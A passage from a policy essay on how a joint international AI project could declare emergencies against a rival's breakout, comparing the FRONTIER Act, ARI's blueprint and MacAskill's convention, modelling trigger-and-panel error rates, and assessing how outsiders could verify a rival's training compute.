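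A Secretary who needs to act quickly can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", with or without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice first, and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps by explaining in writing that the danger leaves no time for them, but must then promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem after issuing the order. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't follow it with another provisional order on the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

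The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing on the provisional order, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the hearing officer is the Secretary or someone the Secretary picks. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is still in force. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

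Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March, the last possible day. The Secretary has until 10 April to decide, and the provisional order expires on 15 April. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July. The developer could be under an order for four and a half months before the Secretary had to reassess the evidence.

No court can review or suspend a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. In the example, the developer might wait six weeks before a judge could hear an ordinary challenge. The case would then go to the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within ten days. The final order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse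 of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, judges ask whether the Secretary reasoned properly from the evidence and don't substitute their own view of the danger.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, expressly including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. A President could still try to rely on another ground, such as ordinary trade policy, but the exclusivity clause also covers actions that rest only in "substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

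The bill mixes rules and discretion at almost every step:

| Step | What the text fixes | What it leaves to the Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Nothing case by case |
| Danger | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage | Whether the risk is foreseeable, material and "present or impending" |
| Opening the power | A determination, then a written finding with reasons | Whether to act at all |
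| Technical assessment | Needed for a finding if relevant methods exist | Whether to publish any methods |
| Notice | Due before a provisional order | Whether there is time for it |
| Response | The order must describe the restrictions and the terms for lifting them | How much to restrict, and for whom |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90 | Whether to renew, with no limit on the number of renewals |
| Ending | The order must end once its terms are met or the danger has passed | Whether either has happened |

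Rules mostly govern the time limits, documents and penalties. A company that defies an order would pay up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully defies one could go to prison for ten years. The decision to invoke the authority is mostly a matter of judgment. It refers to 50 people and $1 billion, but those figures describe harm that has not happened yet, so someone still has to decide how likely that harm is.

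One of the fixed parts, the 10^26-operation threshold, could prevent the Secretary from acting in an emergency. The Under Secretary may raise the threshold by regulation but may not lower it. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, Section 8 would give the Secretary no power over it, however strong the evidence. The exclusivity clause would not cover that model either, so the government would again have to improvise with other laws. A joint project that prefers declarations should check its definitions for fixed limits like this.

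The hearing would be harder for a joint project to copy. Under Section 8, a developer already knows its own model and gets to see everything the Secretary relied on. In the five-member example, B and C would be asking to see A's secret intelligence about somebody else. Section 8 allows classified annexes in reports to Congress but has no similar exception for the hearing. A joint project would need such an exception, or an assessor who could see the evidence on behalf of B and C.

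### Three days instead of forty-five

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal AI law that relies more on written standards. Under the blueprint, the government would set minimum safety standards and examine developers against them. ARI accepts that fixed standards may fail to anticipate a particular danger and that changing them may take too long, so it proposes a "residual" emergency power for those cases.

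Only senior federal officials in named offices could use this power, with advice from technical staff. They could halt development or deployment, order particular protections, or recall a model already in service. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. After a timely request, the order would stay in force during an expedited court review, but it would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period, which ARI does not specify. The court would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm" to uphold the order.

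Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to start the court case and can do so only after a final order. ARI would make the government start it, within three days. A declaration that nobody is willing to defend before a judge would end within the week. The court would also consider the evidence of harm directly, a closer review than the FRONTIER Act allows. Officials may have little more than a preliminary case after three days, but they only have to file by then, so the short deadline would slow them less than it might seem to.

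In a joint project, the 72 hours would protect B less than they protect an American company, because any weights A released in the meantime could not be recalled even if the ruling later went B's way. Members who adopt ARI's timetable might therefore allow only reversible steps until the review is over. For example, A could start using the new model inside a secure data centre but wait for the ruling before releasing it to anyone else.

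ARI also tries to make emergency orders rare. Developers would have to state in their own safety frameworks when they will stop, and work should halt during any dispute over whether a protection is adequate. That default makes sense for a regulator worried about a dangerous model, but during a breakout it would let any member who wanted to wait block a decision to act.

### Earlier and broader versions

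In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy organisation, offered Congress a model bill with much wider emergency powers. The *Responsible Advanced AI Act* also included permits for advanced AI and monitoring of hardware. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *RTFB*, the President could declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and only Congress could extend it. The powers included suspending permits, seizing weights, limiting access to hardware and stopping frontier AI work generally, along with any other action consistent with the bill that the new agency's head thought necessary.

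Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* called these powers dictatorial. The article pointed out that the agency's head could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months without a presidential declaration, and that after a declaration the agency could seize and destroy hardware and software. It also objected to provisions outside the emergency section, such as funding the agency from the fines and fees it imposed and limiting how courts could review its rules.

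thezvi answered with a question: if a President concludes that an AI system is an imminent threat to the country, what do the critics want the President to do? Asking Congress to pass a law would take too long. He dislikes states of emergency and accepts that a government may invent one to escape the law, but he thinks a government would act in a real emergency anyway, and that it is worse to let it do so under some other name. The events of June 2026 support his prediction. They don't justify a whole year, though, or an open-ended list of powers. The FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint both let an official act at once and set much shorter limits, so Congress does not have to choose between helplessness and the 2024 bill.

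The Center for AI Policy (2025) described a narrower version of its approach, which exempted developers spending less than $1 billion on training and set out procedures for intervening in an emergency, including compensation for innocent parties. Compensation would also be useful in a joint project. If A had to pay B for a declaration that turned out to be wrong, A would have some reason to wait for better evidence, although money would be a poor remedy for a dangerous release.

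Those bills all give the decision to officials of one country. Christoph's proposed international organisation would give emergency authority to an Executive Council, which could act when an AGI system behaves dangerously or when "unauthorized development threatens global safety". The second ground is close to a rival breakout. The council could order shutdowns, restrict access to compute worldwide and coordinate an international response.

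The proposal provides two ways to invoke these powers. The chair and at least two deputy chairs can jointly approve an action, which the full council must review within 48 hours. Alternatively, two thirds of the "available" council members can adopt emergency measures without the usual consensus, and the full council must review them within seven days. Christoph does not explain how the two routes fit together or who counts as available. The proposal also sorts crises into three levels, each supposedly with its own activation criteria, but it describes the highest only as "existential risks requiring immediate global action", so invoking it is in practice a declaration by judgment.

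The first route would suit a joint project better than giving the decision to a single official, because A could not invoke the authority alone if its partners held the deputy posts. But three people from friendly governments might agree too readily, and the 48-hour review helps B only if the council can reverse what they did. The second route resembles ordinary voting without the veto. B could lose its veto whenever two thirds of those present found the situation serious enough, so it might reasonably doubt that the veto was worth much.

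### An official who does nothing, and an elastic word

Emergency powers that depend on a declaration can fail because nobody makes one. Under Section 8, the Secretary "may" issue an order but is never required to, even after a finding that a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's licensed verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but this duty covers only the very largest developers, and the referral is only for the Secretary's "consideration". Bullock notes that the current Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Jules Robins, whose comments on the 2024 model bill thezvi published, thought one of its biggest failings was that it relied heavily on top officials embracing the spirit of the task.

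Defenders of discretion can reply that a duty to act needs a definition of when it arises. If the law lists the conditions, the duty becomes a fixed trigger with all the gaps described above. If the Secretary had to follow every referral, the private verifiers would in effect make the decision. Discretion also lets an official hold back when an order might reveal an intelligence source or interrupt people who are already fixing the problem.

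That reply is sound, but it doesn't excuse refusing to act without explanation. Section 8 requires reports to Congress on orders that the Secretary issues, renews or withdraws, but not on referrals that the Secretary declines to act on. Drafters could require written reasons for a refusal within a few days and still leave the decision open. The gap would be more serious in a joint project, because the vetoes continue if the named judge does nothing. Members could let a second body declare an emergency when the first fails to decide, but that would give A another place to try.

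The other objection is that "imminent" can be read to cover almost any risk. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, so "present or impending" describes the risk, not the harm. A model that might help somebody build a weapon in five years arguably poses a present risk. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and a Secretary who wanted to stop a disfavoured company would have wide discretion to do so.

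Supporters can fairly answer the demand for a number of days by pointing out that, as with stolen weights, the damage may come long after the last chance to prevent it. A limit of, say, thirty days until the harm would then block action at the only useful moment. They can also point to the other requirements: the casualty and damage figures, the written reasons, the fresh finding for each renewal and the eventual court case. These do limit a long abuse of the power, but they do less against a short one, because for up to 45 days the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination and faces no ordinary court review.

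ARI's wording is tighter, since its court looks for present or imminent harm. A joint project could instead define imminence by the time its own procedures take. If the members normally need thirty days to examine evidence and vote, an emergency would exist only when the chance to respond would probably disappear within that time. The judge would still have to estimate how fast the rival was moving. But A would have to explain why the project could not wait for the normal vote, and B could dispute that without having to prove the rival was harmless.

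## The case for combining the two

A compute threshold and an expert panel tend to fail in different ways. The threshold may be out of date or measure the wrong thing, while the panel may be hasty, timid or under pressure from A. Supporters of combining them hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. Requiring the threshold to be met limits the time-inconsistency problem, and requiring the panel's agreement as well stops an outdated threshold from suspending the vetoes by itself.

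Measurements in such a clause can be either advisory or a precondition for a declaration. If they are advisory, the judges consider them but can declare an emergency whatever the results. If they are a precondition, the judges can't declare one until someone has certified a figure above the threshold, and even then they may decide that there is no emergency.

Developers were discussing a similar division of labour for their own models in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as wanting perplexity to "inform shared safety standards". *OpenAI wants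 limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up. Someone would have to judge whether those safeguards were adequate, even with a numerical measure to mark each step.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, developers can game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity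 rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, especially once a cap had given developers a reason to improve their models in other ways. An emergency trigger based on perplexity alone would miss the same progress, but a panel could also consider what else the rival had improved.

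### MacAskill's convention

In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) applies this approach to an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI would speed up technological change about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The plan is a high-level sketch that he does not intend to develop further. Forethought includes the plan in its series on an international AGI project because such a convention might make the project more likely.

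The convention would be set in motion when the world crossed a threshold defined in advance, which resembles a fixed trigger. In legal terms, however, this is a declaration, because a panel of leading experts would make the final decision on whether the threshold had been crossed. The panel would use benchmarks only as guidelines. These could include scores on AI tests, measures of investment in AI and macroeconomic indicators.

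The United States would commit beforehand to pausing frontier AI development for one month once the panel had decided. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on matters with little or no regulation. MacAskill's examples include limits on further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once machines can do the work of soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own development and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing model weights. MacAskill expects the US would probably still have the final say, and compares this with the US role in writing the United Nations Charter.

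The panel should act before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country by threatening to steal its model weights, withhold equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. But it should wait until politicians can see that an intelligence explosion may be close, and until AI is good enough to help the delegates deliberate. MacAskill hopes that a formal finding will turn a gradual process into a definite event, which governments and the public find easier to respond to.

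If AI went from the threshold to overwhelming capability within days or weeks, the delegates would meet too late. MacAskill accepts this but thinks such speed is very unlikely, and expects the change to take months or a few years. He adds that if governments made agreements in advance, the pause could start as soon as AI crossed the threshold. However, the panel would still need time to decide that AI had crossed it. MacAskill does not specify who would choose the experts, how many would have to agree or how long they could take.

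A leader only a few months ahead might also refuse to give up one of those months. MacAskill expects the leader to be more than a month ahead, but he concedes that the plan could fail here. The pause would also give countries further behind an extra month to steal weights. MacAskill replies that they would probably gain more from joining the convention. Neither reply helps much when a joint project faces a breakout, because by then its lead has nearly gone and the rival may have no interest in a convention. Such a project could use MacAskill's way of making the finding, but it would need a different response.

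A reader who commented on the proposal worried that someone would declare the explosion early because AI had met a benchmark, even though progress was clearly not exploding. The same reader feared that everyone might neglect gradually growing dangers while waiting for an explosion that never came. The panel offers some protection against a misleading benchmark, since it can decline to act on a high test score if it finds nothing unusual in the economy, but not against experts who have wanted a convention for years and are too ready to see the threshold crossed. A needless convention would delay development by a month and make governments less likely to believe the panel the next time.

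The reader also suggested that some countries might make larger concessions because they expected never to have to honour them. B could sign an emergency clause for the same reason. That would help the founders reach agreement, but B would be less ready to accept the result if the panel declared an emergency.

### Four ways to connect a trigger and a panel

MacAskill's panel can act against the benchmarks, so its judgment alone decides the outcome. Drafters who want the measurement to have legal effect can choose from four main designs. Suppose the clause sets its trigger at 10^27 FLOP and also creates a panel of experts.

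- The trigger opens emergency authority alone. Once the assessor certifies that the rival has passed 10^27, the vetoes lapse, and the panel can only advise on the response.
- The trigger and the panel must agree. The assessor certifies the figure, and the panel then decides whether it amounts to an emergency. The FRONTIER Act works roughly like this, because the Secretary can act only against models above 10^26 operations and must also find an imminent catastrophic risk. Committees that review famine data before anyone announces a famine play a similar part.
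- Either suffices. The vetoes lapse if the assessor certifies the figure, and also if the panel finds an emergency below the line.
- The trigger opens authority for a few days unless the panel cancels it. The project can start to respond at once while the panel examines the evidence.

The last design, a provisional opening, also needs a rule for whether the authority lapses or continues if the panel is still divided when the few days are over. B will want it to lapse, because A would then have to persuade a majority of the panel rather than just keep it from reaching a decision.

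### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers helps to compare the designs. Suppose the chance of a rival breakout is 2% in any quarter, or about 8% a year. The trigger catches 80% of breakouts and raises a false alarm in 5% of quiet quarters. The panel catches 90% and raises a false alarm in 10%. Let p be the chance of a breakout, s the share of breakouts that a design catches and f its false-alarm rate. The chance that an alarm is real is then

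ps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

For the trigger alone, this probability is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%. The trigger fires wrongly in only one quiet quarter out of twenty, but quiet quarters are so much more common than breakouts that it produces about three false alarms for every real one.

If the trigger and the panel err independently, their combined rates can be found by multiplication. When both must agree, s is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and f is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. When either suffices, a breakout goes undetected only if both miss it, so s is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98, while f rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. The table gives the results for 10,000 imaginary quarters, of which 200 contain a breakout.

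| Design | Real alarms | False alarms | Breakouts missed | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 160 | 490 | 20% | 25% |
| Panel alone | 180 | 980 | 10% | 16% |
| Both must agree | 144 | 49 | 28% | 75% |
| Either suffices | 196 | 1,421 | 2% | 12% |

A provisional opening begins with the same 650 alarms as the trigger alone. The panel then cancels 441 of the 490 false ones and, by mistake, 16 of the 160 real ones. The remaining alarms are the same as if the trigger and the panel both had to agree, but the project has had emergency authority for a few days in all 650 cases.

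The trigger alone would wrongly suspend the vetoes about once every five years. If either the trigger or a declaration were enough, this would happen more than once every two years, and B might reasonably feel that it had no veto at all. If both were required, it would happen about once in fifty years, but the vetoes would still be in place during more than a quarter of real breakouts.

The best design depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. On these figures, requiring both the trigger and the panel is best if a missed emergency is less than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. Letting either one invoke the powers is best if it is more than about 28 times as bad, and letting the panel decide alone is best between those values. The trigger alone is never best, so its supporters need another argument for it, and speed is the obvious one.

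### When both checks rely on the same source

The 75% figure depends on the panel making its mistakes independently of the trigger. This is doubtful in the five-member example, because the assessor would certify the size of the rival's run largely from A's intelligence, and the panel would read the same report. If A's source has lied, or has confused planned chips with installed ones, the trigger and the panel will probably both be wrong.

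Suppose the panel still raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet quarters but accepts half of the trigger's false alarms, where independence would have it accept a tenth. Both checks would then be wrong together 245 times, not 49, and the chance that a joint alarm is real would fall from 75% to 37%. It does not take a strong link between the errors to do this. If the false-alarm rates are f₁ and f₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, the chance of a joint false alarm is

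f₁f₂ + ρ√[f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)].

With false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of about 0.3 is enough to multiply the joint false alarms by five. In the extreme case, the panel accepts everything the trigger flags, so it gives B no independent check, and an alarm is real only 25% of the time, the same as with no panel.

Shared sources also weaken the design in which either the trigger or the panel can invoke the powers. If a rival hides its work well enough to deceive both, the trigger may also miss every breakout that the panel misses. The project would then miss 10% of breakouts instead of 2%.

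Adding more experts to the panel does little to fix this if they all read the same file. It would help more to give the panel evidence that A did not collect, such as B's own intelligence or records of chip sales, or at least to let it question A's analysts about how they know what they report. Drafters could also require the trigger and the panel to rely on different kinds of evidence, such as compute for the trigger and signs of new capabilities for the panel.

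### What delay does to the ranking

The comparison so far has left out how an alarm's usefulness depends on when it comes. A panel needs time to assemble and read the evidence, and a joint project might take longer than a single government. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the weaknesses of a multinational project, along with the danger of falling behind competitors.

Suppose the assessor can certify the trigger within a day while the panel needs a week, and that in 30% of breakouts a week is too long. A design that requires both then catches only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%, of breakouts in time, while one that accepts either still catches 93%. The trigger alone still catches 80%, and it now both misses fewer breakouts and raises fewer false alarms than the panel alone. Once delay counts as well as accuracy, the trigger alone does the least expected harm of these designs if a missed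 emergency is between about 7 and 37 times as harmful as a false alarm.

A provisional opening keeps most of this speed. Suppose a false alarm that the panel cancels after a week does a tenth of the harm of one that continues. A provisional opening then does less total harm than any of the other designs when a missed emergency is between about 1 and 25 times as harmful as a lasting false alarm, even if every real emergency that the panel wrongly cancels counts as missed.

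That result holds only if the project can undo what it did during the week. If A had already released weights, a provisional opening would cause as much harm through false alarms as the trigger alone, and it would also stop some responses to real emergencies. It would then be worse than the trigger alone, however false alarms are weighed against missed emergencies.

### Different designs for different powers

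A clause can use different designs for different powers, because a false alarm does more harm under some powers than under others. If a missed emergency is a hundred times worse than wrongly stopping a model, letting either the trigger or the panel stop it does the least harm overall, with or without the week's delay. For releasing weights over B's objection, requiring both does the least harm if a missed emergency is only five times worse than a wrongful release, even though the delay means the project acts in time in only half of all breakouts.

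A provisional opening suits steps that the project can reverse, such as using the new model inside a secure data centre or borrowing chips from the project's other work. It would work less well if a week of AI-assisted research gave A knowledge that its partners could never take back.

A power to stop AI development can also do harm if it is used by mistake. If a false alarm triggered MacAskill's pause, a front-runner only five weeks ahead would lose most of its lead. A joint project racing a rival could lose ground in the same way if one member could halt training on weak evidence. Drafters should therefore consider how much harm a mistaken use of each power would do, as well as whether the power stops something or allows it.

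### A limit with an escape clause

The error rates above do not depend on what A wants. But if A knows which figure will suspend the vetoes, it may choose its evidence to match. Halac and Yared (2020) study a general form of this problem in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*. Someone sets rules for a decision-maker who is better informed but biased towards going too far, and the rule-setter can check the decision-maker's information at a cost. For example, a head office sets a budget for a division manager who knows the business better but wants a larger division.

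The 2016 working paper, *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, sets out the mathematics. Here A is the decision-maker, and its partners as a group set the rules. Let γ be how urgent the situation really is, which only A knows, and π how far A goes in response. The partners' welfare is U_P(γ, π), and A's is

U_A(γ, π) = γπ + b(π),

where b bends downwards, so that A does not always want the largest possible response. Both sides want a larger response when γ is higher, but ∂U_A/∂π > ∂U_P/∂π, which means that A always gains more than its partners from going a little further. An audit costs φ and reveals γ exactly.

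If audits are impossible, the best rule under fairly mild assumptions is to let A do what it likes up to a cap, π\*. With audits, the partners can add an escape clause. A may still choose anything up to π\* without a check, or it can ask for an audit. If the audit shows that γ is above a second cutoff, γ\*\*, A may go as far as is best for the partners at that level of urgency. If γ is lower, the partners punish A for asking.

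Halac and Yared prove that this combination is the best possible rule when audits are cheap enough and worth using at all. Auditing the most urgent cases lets A respond properly to them. It also restrains A in milder cases, because A can no longer pass off a moderate threat as a grave one. Auditing every case is never best, however cheap audits are, because a low cap restrains A in the mildest cases at a lower cost.

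In the five-member example, A could shorten the remaining three months of safety tests. Suppose the right cut is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 weeks, and A always wants to cut two weeks more than that. The partners' loss is half the square of the error in weeks. Without audits, the best cap on the cut is ten weeks, and A cuts two weeks too many in two thirds of cases. If an audit adds 0.08 to the loss, as much as an error of 0.4 weeks would, the best cap falls to 0.4 weeks, or about three days. A can then cut more only by proving that the right cut is above 0.8 weeks. Verification with such a small burden makes the ordinary rule much stricter, because the partners no longer need to leave room in it for emergencies.

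When audits cost more, the partners may do better to check only the middle range and let A take the most drastic steps unchecked. This saves on audits, but a joint project could hardly accept it, since it would exempt the actions that B fears most. The partners would also have to let A go further than an audit had shown to be right, because otherwise A would not agree to an audit in the middle range. Halac and Yared find that if the partners can't bind themselves to do that, a limit with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile. Members of a joint project probably can't bind themselves in this way, which makes their choice simpler.

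Governments already use such rules for their budgets. Halac and Yared note that until 2010, Germany could depart from its fiscal rule in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later version requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, and parliament must approve the exception and a plan to repay the extra debt. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) wants fiscal rules to be simple, flexible and enforceable, but finds it very difficult to achieve all three at once. Many governments also have a fiscal rule but no independent body to monitor it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office counted about 120 economies with a fiscal rule at the end of 2024, but only 52 countries with a fiscal council.

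Governments do break these limits. In later work, Halac and Yared report that they do so more often where institutions are weak, where the limit is strict and after a bad shock to the budget. A joint project in the middle of a breakout could well combine a young institution, a strict limit and a severe shock.

### Where a hostile rival breaks the model

A does not know the rival's position the way a manager knows their own project or a government knows its own spending needs. It has an intelligence report, which may be wrong even if A passes it on honestly. Khalfan (2023), in *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection*, studies a related problem in which the informed party has only an imperfect signal. Among rules that treat strong and weak signals differently, the best one inspects everyone who reports a strong signal and approves the request only if the inspection result is good enough.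 For a joint project, this suggests that an alarming report should bring more scrutiny, however sincere A is. But Khalfan, like Halac and Yared, still assumes that an inspection reveals the truth.

No member of the joint project can order an inspection of the rival, so the panel can check only whether A has reported its intelligence fairly. If an audit is sometimes inconclusive but never wrong, the partners can still punish A for exaggerating, though they need a separate rule for inconclusive audits. If audits can be wrong, the partners will sometimes punish A for telling the truth. Halac and Yared, who discuss imperfect audits only briefly, expect their results to hold when the errors are small. Very inaccurate audits would be little more than a burden on A before it can act.

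The model also leaves out the rival's strategy. It treats γ as a fact about the world, but a hostile developer can influence what the auditor finds by hiding a training run or exaggerating one. The developer might even want the joint project to declare an emergency, if the resulting quarrel over vetoes would slow the project down.

Another weak point is that Halac and Yared assume the partners can impose whatever penalty they need on a decision-maker who misuses the escape clause, but B can do little to a member that supplies most of the chips. The model also treats what the partners want as the correct response, although they have biases too, and B may prefer too little action as firmly as A prefers too much. Finally, the model leaves out time, so an audit costs φ but never arrives too late.

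Requiring strict proof can make matters worse when the members mostly trust each other. *The Limits of Verifiability* presents another economic model, in which tying claims to evidence makes them more credible but stops people from sharing knowledge they can't prove. Verification improves communication when their interests diverge enough but hinders it when their interests are close. A's analysts may have good reason to distrust a reassuring document without being able to show why. A panel could hear that judgment and record it separately from the documented facts, but B would want the certified figure to rest on the documents alone.

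Drafters can do more about inconclusive audits than about any of the other gaps, and with a secretive rival such audits may be the usual result. If the trigger and the panel must agree, the vetoes stay in place when the panel can't reach a finding. If the authority opens provisionally, the clause has to state whether an inconclusive audit ends it or lets it continue.

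## Whether a rival's use of computing power can be verified

To certify that the rival's run in the five-member example is above 10^27 FLOP, the assessor has to know that the rival has enough chips, that they are running, and that they are training a frontier model rather than serving customers or forecasting the weather. Outsiders can often establish that chips exist and sometimes that they are running, but without the rival's cooperation they can seldom tell what the chips are computing.

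### What outsiders can see

Advanced AI chips pass through very few companies, so records of production and sales are informative. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Such records show that chips exist and who bought them, but not where they are now or whether anyone has switched them on.

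These records are useful to a joint project because A doesn't control all of them. Forethought's list of founders includes the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which could supply evidence that didn't come from A's intelligence service. But Taiwan is not on the list, and a rival with its own chip industry would not share its records.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Data centre size is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few ordinary buildings of its size have, since it may cover only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

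Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centres can be reliably detected only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate rests largely on one classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public images. But the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. They can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal.

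*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an underwater or otherwise well-hidden data centre would be hard to find through inspections or suppliers' records. It is unclear whether anyone could train a frontier model underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy underwater data centres would be to detect, and considers using heat, sound and images to find them.

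Heat images and electricity records are better evidence that chips are running. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do the same. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW. Outsiders also need a utility's help to read its records, and a state could generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

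Chips could also report where they are. In one method, a chip responds to a signal from a trusted server, and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. This works only if the chip has the right software and its owner lets it respond. Inspectors can see much more, but they too need permission to enter.

The remaining evidence would come from people. An engineer who worked on the run, or a spy who read the rival's plans, could say what the run was for and how large it would be, which no photograph can show. The assessor would then have to decide whether to believe one person, who might have misunderstood the plans or have a reason to exaggerate. Small sites also employ fewer people who might talk.

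| Evidence | Do the chips exist? | Are they running? | Are they training a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Yes, for most chips | No | No |
| Satellite photographs | Likely, at sites above 10 MW | A weak sign | No |
| Heat images | A supporting sign | Likely, at large sites | No |
| Electricity records | A supporting sign | Likely, though other industries look similar | No |
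| Chip location checks | Yes, if the chip answers | It is switched on | No |
| Inspections | Yes, at the sites inspected | Yes | Only with access to the work itself |
| Insiders | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly, if the account is reliable |

Cooperating developers can fill in the last column. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the purpose and chip-hours of every job its chips run, and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. They argue that the basic scheme would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to deceive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators who would see much the same data as the company's own risk teams. A joint project could demand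 such access from its members but has no way to demand it from a rival.

### How many chips, for how long

The size of a run limits how well a rival can hide it. If N chips each do r useful operations a second, a run of C operations takes

t = C / (N × r).

An H100 can do almost 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, but it loses much of this capacity waiting for data and for other chips. If 4 × 10^14 of those operations are useful, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

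Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, has a peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, and a server with eight of them draws up to 14.3 kilowatts. If the same 40% of the peak is useful, each chip does about 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Run of 10^26 FLOP | Time with 100,000 chips | Power | Time with 10,000 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 29 days | 130 MW | 290 days | 13 MW |
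| B200 | 13 days | 180 MW | 130 days | 18 MW |

The power figures cover the servers but not the cooling. The newer chips draw more power but finish much sooner, so the whole run uses about 55 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 90 on H100s.

A developer could therefore train a 10^26-operation model in four to ten months at a site close to the smallest size that satellite images reliably reveal. The run in A's report would be much harder to hide. Finishing 3 × 10^27 operations in six months would take about 210,000 B200 chips drawing 380 MW. B could look for a site of that size in commercial satellite images, and if it found nothing, it would have good reason to question A's report. This check would be weaker if A spread the chips over several smaller sites.

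Even if B found the site, it would not know the size of the training run. Suppose images show a data centre that draws 130 MW and has been running for 60 days. If it holds H100s and half of them are serving customers, the rival has used about 1 × 10^26 operations for training. If it holds B200s that are all training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, the figure is nearly 7 × 10^26. B could not tell from the images which case was true. The FRONTIER Act counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic reaches the threshold in half the time, with no comparable gain in what the model can do.

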